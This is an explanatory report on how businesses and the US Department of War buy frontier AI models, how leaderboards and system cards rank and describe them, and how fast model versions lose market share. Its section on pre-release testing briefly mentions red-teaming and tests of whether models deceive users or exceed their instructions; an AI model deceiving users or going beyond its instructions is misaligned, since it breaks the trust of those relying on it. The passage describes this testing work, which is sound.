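# Buying AI models by benchmark rank and novelty, and the pressure for rapid releases

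## How frontier models are bought, ranked and tested before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. In late November 2026 the leading ones included Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Neon from Google. Companies and government agencies use such models to write software, analyse documents and answer customers. Nearly all of them rent access to someone else's model, because few organisations have the data, computing power and expertise to train their own. New models come out quickly. Neon was Google's fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Buyers may be part of the reason. If they choose models by public ranking and switch quickly to the newest, developers have a reason to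 release sooner, test for less time and focus on raising the score itself.

### What the customer gets

A model version is a fixed set of weights that a developer releases on a given date under a given name. The weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model answers. If they change, the customer has a different product, even if the name only changes from 6.1 to 6.2. A newer version can be better on average but worse at a particular job. Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 2 points higher than its predecessor overall but 3 points lower as a coding agent. Most of the coding decline came from one test in which the new version left out key facts more often.

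Even the version's name only partly determines what the customer receives. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering, and its scores in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* range from 43 at the lowest setting to 57 at the highest. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards on Fable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the next release, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers sent safety-flagged requests to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output.

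Organisations buy access to models in three main ways. The most direct is an application programming interface (API), through which the customer's software sends requests over the internet to the developer's computers and receives the model's answers. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes separate charges for the text a customer sends, the text the model writes, the model's intermediate reasoning, and repeated text that the provider has stored and can process with less computation. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

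Customers can also buy models through a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent computing power to most large organisations, and all three sell Anthropic's models alongside others, so a buyer can add a model to an existing account. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through a single interface, which, as Demirer and colleagues point out, makes switching between them easier.

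The remaining route is to buy an application with a model inside it, such as a chatbot subscription or a coding tool, often licensed per user. The application's supplier usually picks the model version and can change it without any decision by the customer. When Google released Neon, it replaced the earlier Gemini 4 Argon with it in the Gemini app, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

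### The steps of a purchase

Companies have begun to buy AI models much as they buy other software, according to *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a spring 2025 report by Wang, Xu and colleagues for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They surveyed 100 chief information officers and spoke with more than two dozen buyers.

Buyers start with a shortlist, because hundreds of models are on sale and no buyer can try them all. Public rankings serve as a first filter, as the research firm Gartner's charts of suppliers have long done for ordinary software. Existing relationships with suppliers also narrow the list, so a company that already runs on Google's cloud will probably look at Google's models.

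The buyer then tests the shortlisted models on its own work, often with a "golden dataset", a set of cases for which staff have already agreed the right answers, and collects the opinions of the employees who will use the system. One executive told Wang and colleagues that "it's hard to pick without really trialing things". A careful trial can overturn the shortlist's order, but the buyer is still choosing only among the models on it.

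The security review covers where the provider processes the buyer's data, how long it keeps the data, and who can read it. The answers often determine how an organisation buys a model, since some trust only their existing cloud company and others will deal directly with a developer to get the latest model on the day it is released.

The two sides then agree on a contract that sets the price per token or per user, how data is handled and the level of service. It may also set how long the customer can keep one unchanged version of the model, known as version pinning. Government agencies follow a more formal process to reach a contract, publishing procurement criteria for accepting, scoring or rejecting bids. Some of these criteria are gates, minimum requirements that a bid must meet before its other merits are considered.

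The last step is the upgrade, which the customer must consider each time a new version appears. For a simple use, switching may take one line of code. It takes far more work where the model is an agent carrying out a long task in many steps, because staff have written pages of instructions to suit the way one version behaves, and a change in any step can upset the later ones. The cautious course is to repeat the trial, but new versions come out so often that there is little time for it. Artificial Analysis published its launch reports on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks apart, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. A buyer that takes three months to go from shortlist to signature may be signing for a version that the developer has already replaced. By late November, Artificial Analysis had marked GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, as deprecated and was suggesting GPT-6.2 Astra in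 its place, although three providers still sold the older version.

### Two kinds of leaderboard

Testers compare models by scoring them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. The company Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. Graders check the answers against 1,275 criteria, and a model earns credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led in early September 2026 with 33.2%.

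A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, either by benchmark scores or by people's votes between answers. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite of the first kind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it is a weighted average of nine benchmarks:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

where each s is a model's score on one benchmark, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the weights w add up to 1. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge count for a quarter each. Four of the nine benchmarks carry 15% of the total, three carry 10%, and two, GDP.pdf among them, carry 5%. A gain of ten points on a benchmark with a 15% weight therefore lifts the index by 1.5 points. The top of the ranking in late November 2026, drawn from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* and its launch reports, was close enough for that to matter:

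| Model (highest effort setting) | Index score | Average cost per index task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |

The models in third, fourth and fifth place each scored one point below the model ranked just above them, so a ten-point gain on a single heavily weighted benchmark could move a model up a place. The top-ranked model cost more than six times as much per task as the second.

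An average like this leaves out information that a buyer may care about. Artificial Analysis scores most of the tests by the share of first attempts that succeed, averaged over any repeats. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks would therefore get the same score as one that solves each task half the time, though only the first would let a customer learn which jobs to give it. The index is also mainly in English and about text, and it includes no information about what safety testing a developer did.

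A model's score can change because the index has changed. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks to its index, upgraded three and removed three, partly to replace questions that had become too easy or too public. Private tests or held-out answers now account for 60% of the index. The top score was 66 at the start of September and 58 on the day of the revision. No model had become worse, so a buyer who compared the two scores would have been misled.

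Vote-based rankings work differently. On Arena, the best-known one, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

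With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model wins about 64% of comparisons. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful.

Leads at the top are much smaller than 100 points. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the formula, that 24-point gap means visitors would prefer Carbon in about 53 out of 100 comparisons. Seventh and tenth place were two points apart, well within the margin of error.

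The model ranked first on the index came seventh in the votes, while the model with the most votes ranked fourth on the index. Some disagreement is natural, since voters choose the answer they like and many cannot check whether it is correct. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found a similar split in early November, when OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in people's preferences. Because different rankings can put different models first, developers have some choice about which result to advertise. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks.

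### Testing before release

Pre-release testing consists of the safety and capability tests run on a model before the developer offers it to customers. The capability tests overlap with the benchmarks above. The safety tests check, for instance, whether the model would give real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers also try to prompt the model into ignoring its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming, and place it in simulated jobs to see whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. Some tests are automated and take hours. Those that require specialists or reading long records of an agent's actions can take weeks. If testers find a fault, the developer may have to retrain the model and test it again.

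Developers' own staff do most of the testing of frontier models. Independent evaluators do a smaller part, often before release. They include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They usually work by agreement with the developer, who decides how much time and access they get and may give them an earlier snapshot of the model than the one that goes on sale.

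The value of outside testing before a model's release depends on what was tested. Artificial Analysis evaluated Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before their launches and published an index score, a rank and a cost from that work. These results are useful to customers, but they are not evidence about misuse or deception.

The main public record of safety tests is the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer typically describes the model, gives the results of dangerous-capability and behaviour tests, and explains which safeguards it added and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It sometimes also summarises what outside evaluators found. Cards can run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of benchmark scores against rival models and refers readers to the system card for the methods,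 so buyers see the benchmark comparison first. A system card is a disclosure rather than an audit, because the developer writes it and selects most of the tests. Two developers' cards may have few tests in common.

### The claim as a chain of links

The argument that purchasing habits hurry developers and weaken testing joins four statements, each of which leads to the next:

1. Buyers reward rank and novelty. They favour models near the top of a leaderboard and move quickly to new versions.
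2. A lead therefore earns more. The relevant quantity is capability-sensitivity, meaning how strongly a model's market share responds to its measured capability relative to rivals.
3. Developers therefore release sooner, and the release interval, the time between one model version and the developer's next, gets shorter.
4. Testing then shrinks to fit the interval, and developers turn to benchmark optimization, work that raises a model's test score by more than it raises its usefulness.

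Each link needs its own evidence. Surveys and purchase records are relevant to the first link, and sales data from before and after a release to the second. For the third, release dates can show that intervals have shortened, but not why. Useful evidence for the fourth would include how long testers had with each version and whether models do worse on fresh questions than on published ones. All four links together are also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%.

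An episode from September 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether competition over rank speeds up releases. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief publicly mocked Google after a new Meta model passed all of Google's on the Intelligence Index, where Google's best stood tenth. Rank clearly mattered to the rivals, and Google had been releasing its smaller models very quickly, but its flagship, due in June, was still in testing.

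The later links could also hold without the earlier ones. Developers may race for investors, researchers or prestige. If so, testing could shrink regardless of how customers behaved, and changing purchasing rules would do little to restore it.

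## What buyers look at when they choose a model

The claim that buyers reward rank and novelty can refer to three habits: choosing a model for its place on a leaderboard, upgrading to a newer version from the current supplier, and switching to another supplier. A bank that has built its software around Claude may adopt every new Claude model within weeks without ever looking at a leaderboard. A firm that picked the top-ranked model in 2024 may still be using it.

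Buyers who choose by rank reward developers for high scores. Buyers who upgrade to new versions reward frequent releases, although they would have spent much of the same money on the old version. Buyers who switch developers move their spending directly from one rival to another, so switching is the habit most likely to make a late release expensive.

### Who ran the surveys

Most of the evidence on buyers' reasons comes from venture capital firms that have invested in model developers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes Andreessen Horowitz's follow-up to its 2025 survey of chief information officers, and discloses that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed people who build applications on AI models.

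| Survey | Date | Who answered | Sponsor's investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Data to 8 May 2025 | 100 chief information officers in 15 industries | OpenAI |
| Menlo Ventures | 30 June to 10 July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and at firms with 5,000 or more employees | Anthropic, OpenRouter |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Published 30 January 2026 | 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | OpenAI |

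Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz each found that a company they had invested in led the market. Menlo put Anthropic first with 32% of usage, against 25% for OpenAI. Six months later, Wang and colleagues found for Andreessen Horowitz that 78% of firms ran OpenAI's models in production and 44% ran Anthropic's. Both results could be accurate, because Menlo measured the share of AI work each model did and included start-ups, while Andreessen Horowitz counted only large firms, which could each use several suppliers. Figures from a separate panel of about 1,000 companies were similar to Andreessen Horowitz's.

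The samples are also small. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 100 answers could be off by about ten points either way, and Andreessen Horowitz's 2026 sample was not random. An outside company picked the respondents from its own database, which may over-represent firms that are ahead in using AI. Those firms are the most likely to want new models, so the surveys probably overstate how much buyers in general want them.

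### Rank gets a model onto the shortlist

The best direct evidence on rank is a 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, which found that buyers use public benchmarks such as Arena as a first filter. Such a filter rewards being near the top more than being first. In the survey, 37% of respondents used five or more models, and a buyer trying five models has little reason to care about a lead of one or two index points. Wang and colleagues do not report how often buyers chose a lower-ranked model after a trial.

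Their interviews also suggest that raw capability had become less decisive. Buyers were giving more weight to security and cost relative to accuracy and reliability, and one executive explained that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". Companies typically wanted a leading model from a well-known brand for applications that customers see or where performance is critical, but they often chose on cost alone for simple or internal tasks. Many bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already used it at home and liked it.

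### Many upgrade, few switch

In Menlo Ventures' survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier over the previous year, 23% had not changed model, and 11% had switched supplier. Six in seven of those who made a change therefore kept the same supplier. The 11% represents only 16 or 17 people, but even with a generous allowance for error, switching was still far less common than upgrading.

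Customers can upgrade quickly. Within a month of its release in May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had 45% of Anthropic's users in Menlo's sample, while the share on Sonnet 3.5 fell from 83% to 16%. Some of that fall probably began in February, when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7. A developer that sees nearly half its customers move within a month has good reason to think they value new versions.

Customers of other suppliers were slower to adopt new models. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's customers had its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, in production, compared with 46% of OpenAI's customers for GPT 5.2 or 5.2 Pro. Part of the gap exists because OpenAI released GPT 5.2 more than two months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The Anthropic figure also covers only about 44 to 63 firms, depending on whether it includes those still testing. But the pattern had already appeared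 in the 2025 survey, in which 67% of OpenAI's users had older or smaller models in production, compared with 27% of Anthropic's. Many companies had adopted OpenAI's models early, for chatbots and customer support, and found that those models still worked well enough. Anthropic's customers used its models more for programming and data analysis, where executives reported rapid gains in capability.

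In a January 2026 survey, 65% of companies said they preferred to buy AI applications, such as Microsoft's Copilot, from an incumbent supplier when one was available. They cited trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. The question did not cover models, but this preference still limits how much model rankings can influence a purchase. A company that buys Copilot because it already uses Microsoft's software leaves the choice of model to Microsoft, so any competition over rank is among developers who want to supply Microsoft.

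A developer with many customers can lose market share to rivals even when few of those customers switch. According to Menlo, OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, much further than one would expect if only about a tenth of customers switch in a year. The likely explanation is that the market grew. Menlo estimates that spending on models through APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. If a supplier with half the market keeps every customer, but the market doubles and all the new work goes to rivals, its share drops to a quarter.

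Many companies also add suppliers while keeping the old one. The share using three or more model families, in testing or production, rose from 68% to 81% in less than a year. Developers therefore compete largely for new projects. Buyers also draw up shortlists and look at rankings when they start these projects, so rank may matter more to revenue than the 11% suggests.

### What the usage records show

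Executives may misremember what their companies did, or describe it in a flattering way. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting tokens in public data from OpenRouter and customer records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The researchers have industry ties, as Tadelis and Peng work at Microsoft, and Fradkin, who had published an earlier analysis alone, has posts at Amazon and Boston University. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent usage, so they are probably keener on new and capable models than most buyers.

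Buyers switch models quickly. The most-used model usually keeps first place for only a few months. The ten most-used models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September. In February, their developers had not yet released any of them.

Yet most usage goes to models well below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues gave each token the Intelligence Index score of the model that processed it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7. Half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and nine in ten to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Users chose models that were new, good enough and often cheap. Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, inexpensive coding model that xAI released in August 2025, took a substantial share from Google and Anthropic and replaced Claude as programmers' favourite on the site.

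Token counts understate how much of a developer's income depends on frontier models, because better models cost more. Across the models in the study, each extra point on a 100-point index was associated with a price about 4% higher, and ten extra points with a price about 48% higher (e^(0.039 × 10) ≈ 1.48).

Demand for capability also varies greatly by task. In late 2025, the average score of the models people used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Programmers and legal users adopted new versions quickly, while people working on marketing or trivia had not yet moved to the latest version of their preferred model. Buyers may therefore be too varied to treat as one group. The customers who push hardest for the newest and most capable model are a large minority with demanding work, much of it in software.

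The token counts are hard to reconcile with Menlo's claim that builders consistently choose frontier models over cheaper ones. Menlo's respondents build AI products for a living, and Menlo has an interest in the idea that customers pay for performance because it invests in Anthropic, whose best model is also expensive to run. Menlo may also use "frontier" to mean more than the single top-scoring model. Where the two sources conflict, the token counts are better evidence of what customers did, at least for the app developers they cover.

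On upgrading, however, the usage data match Menlo's findings. Demirer and colleagues plotted the daily use of each major new model, and of the five most popular existing ones, for 20 days before and after its launch. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Users later moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although many stayed with the older model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast rather than especially capable, seemed to bring in new usage without much reducing the use of other models. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and 20 days is too short to capture switching by large companies that take months to change supplier.

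The Azure records also weaken the claim that companies use many models. In any month, more than half of Azure's business customers used only one model, and most of those that used several still sent over 90% of their work to a single one. The study suggests that much of the rest was experimentation. Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the study, so the records understate how many models a company used if it used Claude elsewhere.

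### Security and safety as stated reasons

In Menlo's 2024 survey of businesses, 46% named security and safety as a reason to switch models. That answer combines two concerns, so it doesn't necessarily show that buyers reward careful developers, or contradict Menlo's conclusion a year later that businesses switch for performance. When a business buys a model, security largely means protecting its data, and a developer wouldn't improve that protection by spending another month testing whether the model deceives its users.

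The 46% figure also measures stated reasons, and people can sincerely name a reason that rarely decides what they do. None of the three later survey reports discusses whether buyers read system cards or ask how long a developer tested its model. The 46% shows that the subject can come up in a purchase, but it is weak evidence that longer pre-release testing wins customers.

### The Department of War's 30-day rule

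Few buyers put in writing how much they value having the newest model. The US Department of War (2026), still legally the Department of Defense, did so in a memo of 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's use of AI, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He said this would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) singled out the instruction as striking, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) drew defence contractors' attention to it.

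Hegseth did not make the rule a pass/fail requirement. He set no penalty for a bidder that needs 40 days, and he did not specify how much the criterion should count relative to price or quality. He also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as another primary criterion, and told officials to include a term in AI contracts allowing the department to use a model for any lawful purpose.

The rule favors new models regardless of rank, since it doesn't refer to any leaderboard. It also puts little direct pressure on developers to release early. The 30 days start when a model goes on public sale, so a developer can spend three more months testing beforehand without any penalty under the rule. The pressure comes in the weeks after release. Suppliers have to prepare a version for military networks at about the same time as the public one, and the department has to finish its own checks within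 the month or begin them before release.

Hegseth's main reason is that military AI is a race that the faster side will win. He argues that frontier models are improving so quickly that the department cannot rely on versions that are months or years old. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend.

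In the memo, Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, contracting, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a government network). A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department would treat such barriers as operational risks. He did not abolish any particular test, and the tests that Congress requires remain. But the memo also has the AI office rank many projects by speed and impact, so an official who asks for more time to test a model may see the project ranked lower.

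### The arguments for and against the deadline

The strongest argument for the rule is how slow the previous process was. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that Stanley, who heads the AI office, said security authorisation could take up to two years. Suppose a developer releases a new version every 12 weeks, the gap between Artificial Analysis' launch reports on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If authorisation takes six months, two newer versions are on sale before soldiers can use the first. With a 30-day delay, they would have the current version for 54 days out of every 84. An old model is not necessarily safe, since a later version may make fewer mistakes or resist attacks better.

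Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, make the fullest case against the rule, though they agree that many of the old barriers needed removing. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Their main objection is that the department cannot evaluate models as fast as it wants to adopt them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. The department relies heavily on benchmarks that suppliers provide.

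A model's public benchmark score gives a commander little information about whether it can, for example, identify a vehicle in a photograph. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* counted 8,208 studies that benchmarked language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2% of benchmarking studies concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biological threats. In the most recent public test of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for targeting and battlefield information, the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That test dates from 2024. Maven may have improved a great deal since, but nobody outside the programme can check.

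Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried testing defeats the purpose of the rule. Soldiers who don't know when a model fails may stop using it or trust it too much. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had one job and decades of testing, while a general-purpose model has many jobs and its developer may replace it within months.

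Hegseth's comparison of the two risks does not settle how long testing should take. Even if he is right that being slow is more dangerous overall than using imperfectly aligned models, one more week of testing could still prevent more harm than the delay would cause. Whether it would presumably depends on the job. The memo sets the same 30 days for travel forms, where a mistake does little harm, as for choosing targets, where a mistake can kill people.

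The two sides are closer on speed than they seem. Kane and Chaudhry would separate the security check, which determines whether software endangers the network, from the evaluation of what a model can do and how it fails. They would let a new version through the security check provisionally and monitor it continuously afterwards, but keep the evaluation as a separate requirement that nobody could waive. That would save most of the time Hegseth complains about. Whether the evaluation could also fit into 30 days depends on how many testers the department has and whether developers give them access before release.

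### What the department has done since January

The department has been much slower than the rule would suggest. GenAI.mil, its platform for giving chatbots to some three million staff, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials promised other models would soon follow. OpenAI later expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, along with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the launch date to months of security testing.

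One could read this as a failure to meet the deadline or as a sign that security checks remained in place despite it. Either way, it is an imperfect test, because the rule is mainly about updates, and approving a supplier's product for the first time takes more work than updating one already on the network. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a survey from mid-2026 in which no decision-maker in the department reported an authorisation in under six months. Officials are now testing AI agents for some of the paperwork.

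The department's largest change of supplier came from a dispute over contract terms and had little to do with novelty or rank. Anthropic had been its only AI supplier on classified systems. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal, but Claude was still missing from GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok were added.

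Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in May the department approved eight companies' AI for its secret and most highly classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, promised that the military would never again depend on one AI supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Being free to use a model as it wished, and to replace the supplier, mattered more to the department than having every leading model.

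On 5 June President Trump extended the push for speed to all national security agencies. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for them to have the most advanced frontier models "without delay", but also for them to choose technology that suits its intended use. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so they could bring in several suppliers quickly.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, points out that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Agencies should test models before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off, and suppliers may not materially change a model in service without the government's approval. Horowitz, a former defence official, sees much continuity with the previous administration's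 policy but doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out the safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry object that the president identified no office to provide the assurance and no money to pay for it. They also report that by August the department had missed the deadlines for setting up a testing sandbox and an evaluation team that Congress had authorised.

They add that the department missed its own July deadline for showing initial results from its seven priority AI projects and has said nothing about their status. However, one of the seven, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users by early July. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in late November that the AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office and that its website had stopped listing officials below its top two, so outsiders now have less information.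 None of the coverage gives the number of model versions that have reached users within 30 days or the number of bids the criterion has decided.

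## What a lead in capability earns, and how that sets the pace of releases

Surveys show that many buyers upgrade within weeks, but not how much a developer earns by having the better model. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate this from sales records. They treat a model version as an asset, as an accountant would treat a machine, and measure how fast it loses earning power. A model trained in 2024 gives the same answers today as it did at release, so if its sales fall, it is usually because buyers have found something better.

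### The sales records

Zhang and colleagues tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. They calculated revenue by multiplying OpenRouter's public token counts by list prices, and took benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis. Because Artificial Analysis has rescaled its index several times, they built their own scale from 40 sets of benchmark results, using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to link scores across years. One unit on this scale is one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between models. The score of the best model on the market rises by about one unit a year.

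The records cover only OpenRouter's customers, who can switch unusually easily. They exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people using developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly. App users may move just as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the developer usually changes the default model on release day. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reports that after five months models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their customers, compared with roughly 90% for ordinary business software.

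### How quickly a version loses its share

Zhang and colleagues define a frontier version as one in the top tenth for capability when it goes on sale. They tracked 62 such versions from the fourth week after launch, which gave buyers time to adopt them. The median version had lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty weeks, and 96% after a year.

A version's income can hold up while its share falls if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median frontier version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown much faster than the companies whose models it sells. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the version's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

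A developer that falls behind rarely responds by cutting prices, and usually has to release a better model instead. In any given month, fewer than 5% of the versions with private weights changed price, and some of those changes were increases.

A developer also has little time to earn back what a version cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, to repay a training run of $100 million to $1 billion, a version would need to reach annualized sales of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch. Few versions could do that alone, but developers can still make the investment pay because they build several versions from one training run and carry what they learn into the next.

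### Who takes the lost share

A developer loses more when customers switch to a rival than when they move to its own newer model, so the pressure to release quickly depends on where the lost share goes. Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the first-year loss to newer versions from rivals and 10% to 14% to newer versions from the same developer.

A version's share can fall either because its own appeal declines or because the alternatives improve. To separate these causes, the researchers took versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed, and assumed that their appeal to buyers stays constant. On that assumption, a fall in this group's share means the alternatives have improved, and the gains of each newer version show which developer was responsible. This step uses only 28 versions, and resampling them gives a range of 63% to 112% for the rivals' part. (The figure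 can exceed 100% because other changes can work in a version's favour.) Using versions at least a year old instead lowers the rivals' part to 53%.

The method also assumes that a new version takes customers from every other model in proportion to its size. That is hard to square with the finding by Demirer and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new data show the same episode even more starkly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had over 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release. When Zhang and colleagues allowed versions from one developer to compete more closely with each other, the successors' part rose to about a third, with a range of 15% to 62%. The rivals' part was still 79%. (The two add up to more than 100% because, in this calculation, the version's own appeal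 rose.)

The timing of the losses gives less support to the claim that rivals cause them. In the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model, an existing version lost about 23% of its share on average. In the few four-week periods without such a release, it lost about 21%. Versions also didn't lose more when the new model was more capable. Zhang and colleagues explain that comparable models arrive more than once every two weeks, so the effects of several releases overlap in any period they examine. That is plausible, but it means the case for blaming rivals depends on the accounting method and its assumptions.

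### How much more a better model sells

The next step is to estimate how strongly buyers respond to capability. In simplified form, the demand equation is

ln(s_i / s_0) = θk_i − λ ln(p_i) + other terms

Here s_i is version i's share of tokens, k_i is its capability and p_i is its price. The share s_0 belongs to everything outside the study's list of paid models, mainly free versions and little-known models. θ (theta) is capability-sensitivity, and λ (lambda) measures how much a higher price puts buyers off. The other terms allow for speed, the length of text a model can handle, the developer and the week, among other things. Because the equation allows for the developer, θ is estimated by comparing versions from the same company, which keeps the effect of a company's brand out of the estimate.

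Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, give or take about 0.7. One extra unit of capability therefore multiplies a small version's share by e^2.74, or about 15. A more realistic lead of a tenth of a unit, roughly five weeks of progress at the frontier, multiplies the share by about 1.3.

θ measures the reward for capability, which is not quite the same as the reward for rank. A buyer who never reads a leaderboard but tries three models and keeps the best would raise θ as much as a buyer who picks the top-ranked model. The estimate does not depend heavily on one set of tests. It changes by about 11% with scores from Epoch AI's separate index, and is about 30% lower with scores from agent tasks alone.

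The price estimate is much weaker. The study puts λ at 0.69, which would mean that raising a version's price by 10% reduces its share by only about 6%. If that were true, developers could make more money by charging more. The expensive models probably have advantages that the data do not capture, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Other methods in the paper give values up to about 2.

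The difference affects how well a cheap model can compete with a better one. In August 2026, Tunguz (2026) reported that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art, and that the six models with most of the traffic cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5. A price 40 times lower makes up for a capability gap of about 0.9 units, or eleven months of frontier progress, if λ is 0.69, and for more than two and a half years of progress if λ is 2.

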